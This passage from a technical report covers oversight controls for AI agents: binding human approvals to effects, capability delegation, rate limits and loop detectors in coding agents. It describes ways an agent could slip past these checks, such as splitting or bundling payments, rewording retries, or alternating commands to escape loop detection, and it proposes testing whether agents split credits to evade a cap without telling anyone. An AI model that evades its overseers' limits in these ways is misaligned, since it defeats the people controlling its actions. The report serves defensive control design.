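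The test with live agents mainly showed that EffectMatch doesn't interfere with their work. Agents in three setups repeated six tasks for a total of 108 runs, and every run produced the right result before any check. The system at first failed to save three of the 54 results it handled because nothing had triggered the final check. It saved them after a correction. In a separate speed test, it added about a millisecond to a typical local task, not counting time spent on the model or any remote service.

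The main limits concern coverage. Each new operation needs a specification of its approved effects, and each service needs code to observe them. The database tests covered five representative types of boundary but not every way a database can affect the outside world. The GitHub test only checked whether certain fields matched afterwards and did not establish who had changed them.

### Standing approvals in coding agents

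Coding agents run so many commands that approving each outcome separately would be impractical. Their prompts therefore often let the user approve more than the command on the screen, and the options differ in scope:

| Scope | Example in a coding agent | Equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Once | Run this command now | Issue this credit |
| For the session | Run this command without asking until the session ends | Issue credits without asking until the agent's shift ends |
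| By command prefix | Run any command that begins with "git push" | Use any function of the credit tool |
| By pattern | Edit any file in the "docs" folder | Issue credits for any order placed in May |

A prefix rule is easy to understand, but it fixes only the start of a command. Approving "git push", which uploads code, leaves the destination open because the destination usually comes after those words. Someone who wanted to allow uploads only to a test branch would have to include the branch in the rule. A prefix may also fail to match a harmless variation of the same command if the options can go in different places. A pattern that names the operation and the destination separately avoids both problems, though it takes more effort to write.

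Ending an approval with the session has a different weakness, because the length of a session has little to do with risk. A command to deploy the latest version does something different each time the code changes, even though its text stays the same. One approval early in a session might cover ten deployments of code the user has never seen. Here the approval should lapse when the version changes, as it would under EffectMatch.

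Businesses also want standing approvals for payments. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an article by the law firm Ashfords, gives the example of an agent told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order. Nobody reviews the individual payments, so it is less clear what the business has consented to. Such an approval is easier to defend if software can check its conditions exactly. "Matches the purchase order" could mean the same supplier, the same goods and a price no higher than the order's, but the approval has to state this.

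### Binding permission to a capability

A standing approval can instead specify what an agent may do to a particular resource, whatever command it uses. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, builds on the idea of a *capability*, an unforgeable token that names a resource and gives its holder a right to use it. Anyone who delegates a capability can remove rights but never add them. An agent's authority is therefore the overlap of everything held along the chain of delegation:

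authority = *C*₁ ∩ *C*₂ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ,

where *C*₁ is the set of unexpired capabilities of the person at the start and *C*ₙ is the set held by the agent that acts.

Suppose a manager may issue credits and refunds of up to $50. The manager lets the support agent issue credits of up to $20 for complaints 1042 and 1043, and the support agent lets a helper agent handle only complaint 1042. The helper can issue up to $20 in credit for that complaint. It can't issue a refund, because the manager didn't pass that right on. If the manager's permission expires at three o'clock, so does the helper's.

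A capability handles changes in wording better than a command prefix does. The helper can rewrite its call or use another tool that issues credits, and its authority stays the same. But a capability doesn't by itself limit the number of uses. A right to issue $20 credits would allow ten of them unless the shop also limited the total.

Tallam's design keeps track of earlier actions, so it could enforce such a limit. It can also respond to a request by pausing it, escalating it to a person, narrowing its permissions, modifying its arguments, deferring it or rolling it back. Narrowing an approved action is usually safe, but modifying one may need a new approval, just as a change by the agent may. If the software replaces a $20 refund with a $20 credit to comply with a policy, it should compare the credit with the approval before sending it.

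The evidence for this design is limited. Tallam argues that it is correct but doesn't formally prove it, and the tests cover the component that makes policy decisions, not a full system with a live agent. The tests also don't show whether managers would understand how much authority they were granting.

### Which details should bind

The table shows how the four bindings apply to pairs 2 to 5 if the manager approved $20 for complaint 1042 and nothing limits how often the approval can apply. Under the chosen-fields binding, the harness compares the customer, the complaint, the type of operation and the amount.

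| Pair | Exact call | Chosen fields | Outcome: $20 in compensation for complaint 1042 | Class: credits of up to $20 for late parcels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Identical call for a second complaint | Covered, wrongly | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, as the manager would expect |
| 3. Reworded retry | Not covered, even if only "20.00" is new | Covered, whatever the note promises | Covered, whatever the note promises | Covered, whatever the note promises |
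| 4. Refund after a credit | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, wrongly | Not covered |
| 5. Two $10 credits for one of $20 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

No column gives the best answer in every row, but a combination can. For credits, the approval should fix the customer, the complaint number, the form of compensation and the maximum total. The format of the amount, the number of payments and the number of attempts can change. An approval would read "up to $20 in store credit for complaint 1042". The service subtracts each credit from the $20, and the approval ends when nothing is left. The approval is still single-use in that the agent can spend the $20 only once.

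This approval doesn't cover the second complaint in pair 2, even though the call is identical. If the manager wants to avoid a prompt for every late parcel, a standing approval can cover both complaints, as long as each credit cites its own complaint number. In pair 5, both $10 credits go out without asking the manager again. If the manager cares about the number of payments, perhaps because each one carries a fee, the approval should set a maximum number.

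The refund in pair 4 needs a new approval because it takes cash out of the business. If the agent cancels the credit before issuing the refund, the old approval shouldn't become valid again, or the agent could issue and cancel the same credit repeatedly under one approval.

The note in pair 3 is the hardest case, because rewording it needs no new approval unless the promises change. The harness can avoid the problem by resending the saved note unchanged. If the agent has a good reason to rewrite it, a language model could check whether the new version adds a promise, a price or a date, and the harness could ask the manager if it does or if the result is unclear. Such a check will make mistakes, but a false alarm adds only one extra prompt. The harness could also issue the credit at once and hold back only the note.

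Which changes should require a new approval depends on the tool. For a public statement, any change to the text should require one, since the text is the action. For deleting files, a change to the list of files should require one, but a change to the order in which the agent deletes them shouldn't.

### A study of human approvers

These recommendations rest on guesses about which changes managers care about and which they notice. A study could measure both, but would have to do so separately, because people may object to a change when asked about it directly and still miss it in a long queue of prompts.

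For the first part, researchers could ask support managers to approve a credit and then show them an agent's action that differs from it in one detail, such as the amount, the complaint, the form of compensation, the number of payments, the wording of the note or a promise in it. Each manager would say whether the original approval covered the action. If nearly all of them accepted two $10 credits in place of one $20 credit but rejected a refund, the agent should need a new approval to change the total or the form of compensation, but not the number of payments. If the managers disagreed, the shop should let each of them choose which changes need a new approval.

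In the second part, managers would do several days of realistic work under one of three bindings: the exact call, the chosen fields, or the combination recommended above. One request in fifty would contain a change that almost all the managers in the first part had rejected. Every manager would handle the same underlying cases, but which ones produced a prompt would depend on the binding. The researchers would count the harmful changes that took effect, including those the manager never saw, and the legitimate actions refused. They would also measure the time spent.

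The researchers need about 200 harmful changes for each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between a rule that lets through 10 per cent of them and one that lets through 20 per cent. If one request in fifty contains a harmful change, that means 10,000 requests per rule, or 200 each for 50 managers. They would need somewhat more in practice, because decisions by the same manager aren't independent. Raising the share of harmful changes would reduce the number of requests needed, but it would keep the managers unusually alert, so the researchers would learn little about ordinary work.

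If the exact-call rule let through the fewest harmful changes despite its extra prompts, saving time would be the only reason to bind fewer details. If it let through more harmful changes than the combination did, the shop should bind fewer details even where safety is the only concern.

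## What a limit on repeated actions should count

Suppose the shop lets its support agent issue "ten credits an hour". To enforce this, the software could count attempts (requests sent), operations (credits someone intended), effects (credits that reached a customer) or the total amount of money. The table shows the agent's activity over a hypothetical hour.

| What the agent does | Attempts | Operations | Effects | Amount |
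|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a $20 credit three times with one key, because of timeouts | 3 | 1 | 1 | $20 |
| Sends an identical $20 credit for a second late parcel | 1 | 1 | 1 | $20 |
| Sends two $10 credits in place of one of $20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $20 |
| Retries a $20 credit without a key, and both requests run | 2 | 1 | 2 | $40 |
| Sends one bulk request that gives 30 customers $5 each | 1 | 1 | 30 | $150 |
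| Sends a $20 credit that the service rejects | 1 | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 36 | $250 |

The agent has used all ten of its allowed actions if the limit counts attempts, has three left if it counts operations, and is far over if it counts effects. The right unit depends on what the limit is meant to protect.

### Token buckets

A *token bucket* is an allowance that refills at a fixed rate. The bucket starts full, and each action removes a token. When the bucket is empty, the agent has to wait for a new token before acting. If the bucket holds at most *C* tokens and gains *r* tokens an hour, the agent can take at most *C* + *rt* actions in any *t* hours.

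For example, a bucket that holds up to five tokens and gains one every ten minutes allows at most 5 + 6 = 11 credits in any hour. If the agent issues five at 2:00, the sixth has to wait until 2:10. A count that restarts every hour is weaker because, with a limit of ten, the agent could issue ten credits at 2:59 and ten more at 3:00.

The shop still has to choose a unit for the bucket. It could deduct one token per request, per credit or per dollar. If it deducts one per credit, the bulk request in the table requires 30 tokens, so a bucket that holds five would always block it. The agent would have to split the request, or a person would have to approve it.

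### Whether a retry should use up the allowance

A retry should count if the limit protects a server, because every attempt takes processing time. Stacked retries can produce 27 requests per credit, and at that rate a limit of ten operations a minute would let through 270 requests. Retries can also have their own bucket, as in Amazon's client software.

If the limit protects the shop or its customers, a retry with the original key should not count towards it, provided the service uses keys to detect duplicates. A retry without a key may well produce a second credit, so it should count until someone finds out what happened.

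The limit should also count a first attempt whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the shop caps credits at $100 a day, the agent has issued $80, and a request for another $20 times out. If the software counts only confirmed credits, it will let the agent give $20 to someone else. If the first request then runs late, the day's total is $120. The software should therefore reserve the $20 before sending the request and release it only after confirming that the request failed and can't still run. If nobody resolves the outcome, that part of the allowance stays locked.

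Counting attempts can protect customers when each attempt is itself a risk. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which contains the payment rules discussed in the previous section, requires a bank to block access after at most five failed authentications in a row. Each failure could be a thief guessing a password, so it counts even though no money moved.

### How coding agents detect loops

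Another reason to count repeats in coding agents is cost. A stuck agent may send the same command for hours, and the shop or developer pays for the model on every turn. Most loop detectors compare the contents of actions and act after several matches. The table gives thresholds from the documentation or code of five agents: OpenCode, OpenHands, Google's Gemini CLI, Crush (in the file *loop_detection.go*) and OpenClaw (in *Tool-loop detection*).

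| Agent | What has to match | What triggers a response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Tool and arguments | 3 calls in a row; it can then ask the user |
| OpenHands | Tool, action, the model's stated thought, and the result | 4 repeats with the same result, or 3 with errors |
| Gemini CLI | Tool and arguments | 5 calls in a row |
| Crush | A signature computed from the call | More than 5 appearances in the last 10 steps |
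| OpenClaw | Tool and arguments, plus the result for a block | Warning at 10 repeats, block at 20 |

These thresholds are too high to prevent duplicate payments. An agent could issue the same credit three times in a row, and only OpenCode's detector would respond.

Designers disagree about whether calls must also have the same result to count as repeats. If an agent reruns its tests and gets a different failure each time, it is probably making progress, so *atomcode-core 4.23.1*, a code library for another agent, blocks a repeated call only if the output is identical too. OpenClaw has documented both approaches. A different version of its page describes a guard that never compares results, adds a note for the model at the third identical call and ends the turn at the twentieth. That guard is on by default, while the detector in the table is off. The detector's page recommends it for smaller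 models because flagship models rarely need it.

They also differ on whether other calls in between reset the count. If only consecutive calls count, an agent can alternate between two useless commands indefinitely, so OpenHands has a separate check for six or more such cycles. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, has a detector that keeps counting identical calls even when the agent uses other tools in between. This catches the alternation, but it also counts repeated test commands when an agent edits a file, runs the tests and edits again. Developers can exempt a tool they know repeats harmlessly.

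Waiting for a build is the hardest case for all of these methods. Suppose a build takes 25 minutes and the agent checks it once a minute. The calls are identical, and each returns "still running". OpenHands would flag the fourth check if the model wrote the same thought each time. OpenClaw has a separate detector for known polling tools, but it also looks for a lack of change, which is normal during a build. A better solution is a tool that returns only when the build finishes or a time limit expires. The agent then makes one call, and the limit applies to the waiting time.

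A small change in the arguments can keep repeated calls from being counted as repeats. OpenRouter's documentation warns that if the model adds a fresh timestamp to each call, the calls never match. Developers can fix this by naming the fields that matter for each tool, a choice that every content key requires. OpenHands also compares the model's stated thought, which seems likely to make its detector miss loops in which the model repeats a useless command but explains it in new words.

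Gemini CLI also uses a language model to judge whether the agent is stuck. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, explains that this model had been flagging legitimate work, such as adding a header to many files. It received only the recent turns, without the user's original request, and had no instructions to compare the arguments, so calls to one tool on different files looked like repetition. The change, merged on 2 March 2026, includes the request and adds instructions to check file paths, line numbers and content. It also treats rerunning a build as normal. The first check now comes after 40 turns instead of 30, and the default gap between checks is ten turns instead of three.

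The changes to the judge's instructions are sensible, since the original request can show whether a repeat is deliberate or a mistake. Checking later and less often is a cruder remedy, because it reduces false alarms partly by giving the judge fewer chances to raise them. The change came with software tests but no measurement of how many false alarms it removed or how many real loops the judge now misses.

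Other false alarms occur when no action has been repeated. LyalinDotCom reported in *Long-running shell commands incorrectly trigger loop detection* that Gemini CLI warned of a loop during a single slow search.

The command also ended with an error. On the forum of Cursor, another coding agent, a reply in *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes* acknowledged that loop detection can trigger wrongly during long tasks with many changes.

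### Splitting and bundling

An agent can get around a limit on the size of each credit by splitting one into several, as in pair 5, and around a limit on the number of credits by combining several into one. If the shop allows each customer three credits a month, the agent can combine six $10 credits into one $60 credit, unless something else limits the amount. The agent may not be trying to evade a limit. It might split a credit because a tool has a maximum per request, or combine credits because a bulk request is faster.

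A measure *m* is immune to both if it is *additive*. When an agent can replace action *A* with smaller actions *A*₁ to *A*ₖ, this means that

*m*(*A*) = *m*(*A*₁) + … + *m*(*A*ₖ).

The amount of money passes this test, because a $20 credit split into two $10 credits still totals $20. The number of credits fails it, because one credit becomes two. What to count also depends on the limit's purpose. If a model sends five identical calls in a single turn, OpenRouter's detector counts them as one, because the model hasn't yet received a result it could ignore. That is reasonable for detecting a stuck agent, but if each call issues a credit, a payment limit has to count all five.

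Customs officials face the same problem with parcels. Until July 2026, the EU charged no import duty on consignments worth up to €150. PwC's *General Customs Directorate* reports that the EU abolished the exemption partly to stop sellers from splitting consignments. The temporary replacement is a flat duty of €3 per item on many small parcels, so officials now need a definition of an item. According to the European Commission's *EU applies €3 customs duty per item on low-value e-commerce consignments*, three items with different ten-digit tariff codes take up three lines on one type of declaration, and the duty is €9. Where the flat duty applies, importers can't group such goods under the highest tariff rate. A count can work, but only with detailed rules about what may be combined.

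### How financial rules add transactions together

US banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and a customer could otherwise avoid a report by making two smaller deposits. The federal rule (eCFR, *Aggregation*, as of 13 August 2026) therefore treats several cash transactions at any of a bank's domestic branches as one if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The table assumes the bank knows one person is behind each pair.

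| Cash transactions | Does the bank have to report them? |
|---|---|
| $6,000 deposited at one branch and $5,000 at another, both on Tuesday | Yes, as $11,000 |
| $6,000 deposited on Saturday and $5,000 on Monday | Yes, because Saturday's deposit counts as Monday's |
| $6,000 deposited and $5,000 withdrawn on Tuesday | No, because cash in and cash out have separate totals |
| $6,000 deposited on Tuesday and $5,000 on Wednesday | No |

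Separate totals would also help the shop with an agent that keeps issuing and cancelling the same credit. The shop should add up the credits issued and count cancellations separately.

The last row shows that adding amounts doesn't prevent splitting over time. The next section of the code (GPO, 2013) prohibits structuring transactions to evade the reports, but that depends on a person's purpose, which software can't easily check. A shop could instead set a second limit over a longer period, such as $300 a week in addition to a daily limit of $100.

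The $10,000 figure may change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (September 2026) reported that the US Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

European law uses running totals to decide when a small payment needs strong authentication. The limits in articles 11 and 16 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389 are:

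| Type of payment | Maximum per payment | Total since the last strong authentication | Number since the last strong authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 | Five |
| Online | €30 | €100 | Five |

On the usual reading, a payment has to meet the first limit and either of the other two. For online payments, the total covers only earlier payments, so a customer could make four payments of €30, or 51 of €2, before the next one required authentication. The number limit also covers only earlier payments, so read literally it allows six payments, whether they come to €12 or €180. Limiting the total restricts how much a thief can take, while limiting the number means that a long series of tiny payments requires authentication sooner.

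Both counts restart when the customer authenticates, so they measure what has happened since someone last checked who was paying. An equivalent rule for the shop would let the agent issue up to $100 in credits between manager reviews of its work. This works only if a manager actually reviews the work, because if the harness approves its own requests automatically, the count restarts without anyone having looked.

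These European figures still apply, though the EU is replacing the underlying law. PwC Legal (2026) expects most of the new technical standards within 12 to 18 months of the new law entering into force. The UK has already dropped its fixed contactless limits of £100 per payment, £300 in total and five payments in a row. From 19 March 2026, the FCA's *Technical Standards (Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication)* (2025) lets providers skip strong authentication for contactless payments they identify as low risk. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says providers may still consider the value, running total and number of payments. The FCA expected most providers to keep their existing limits for now (*Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits*).

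### When effects have no common unit

These rules support limiting total effects instead of the number of calls, but they all concern money. Emails can be counted in several ways. A limit on deliveries treats one message to 500 customers the same as 500 messages to one customer, although the first spreads a mistake widely and the second floods a single inbox. The shop would do better with two limits, one on the number of different recipients and one on messages per recipient.

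File deletions are harder to limit by counting. The number of files isn't usefully additive, because an agent can pack a thousand files into one archive and delete that. The number of bytes is close to additive but doesn't measure the files' value, since ten gigabytes of temporary files may be worthless while a small spreadsheet may be the only copy of the shop's accounts. The most important factor is whether someone can restore the files, so the software could allow deletions freely where a backup exists and require approval elsewhere.

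Separate limits for each type of effect, such as dollars credited, emails sent and files deleted, are easier for managers to understand than a single limit that requires a conversion table. If each dollar counted as one point, each email as five and each deleted file as fifty, a limit of 1,000 points would let the agent delete twenty files if it issued no credits and sent no email, a trade few managers would want to allow. The cost of repairing the damage is a more meaningful common unit than points, but the harness would have to estimate it before the action, and some losses can't be repaired.

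A limit on money still misses some problems. Ten agents with separate limits of $100 can issue $1,000 between them, so they need a shared record of what they have issued, much as a US bank has to combine transactions from its branches. A limit on the total also doesn't distinguish $200 issued to ten customers with late parcels from $200 issued to one customer who had learned how to persuade the agent. A limit per customer would catch the second case.

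### Evidence for choosing a unit

Logs of past work would help most in choosing what to count. Staff could mark as bad the hours in which the agent did something that a limit should have stopped. For each candidate unit, the shop would set the limit so that it interrupted 1 per cent of the good hours, then compare how many bad hours each limit caught. About 150 bad hours should be enough to distinguish a unit that catches 60 per cent of them from one that catches 75 per cent. A small shop might have to pool its records with other shops or create the failures in a test system.

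Old logs don't show how an agent reacts when a limit stops it. Researchers could test this by setting a limit of $15 per credit, giving agents customers who are owed $20, and recording how often the agents split the payment and whether they tell anyone. If splitting is common, the shop can't rely on a limit per credit and needs a limit on the total. For emails and deletions, records of past mistakes could include how many hours staff spent repairing them. If those hours rose with the number of recipients but hardly at all with the number of messages, recipients would be the better unit for the limit.
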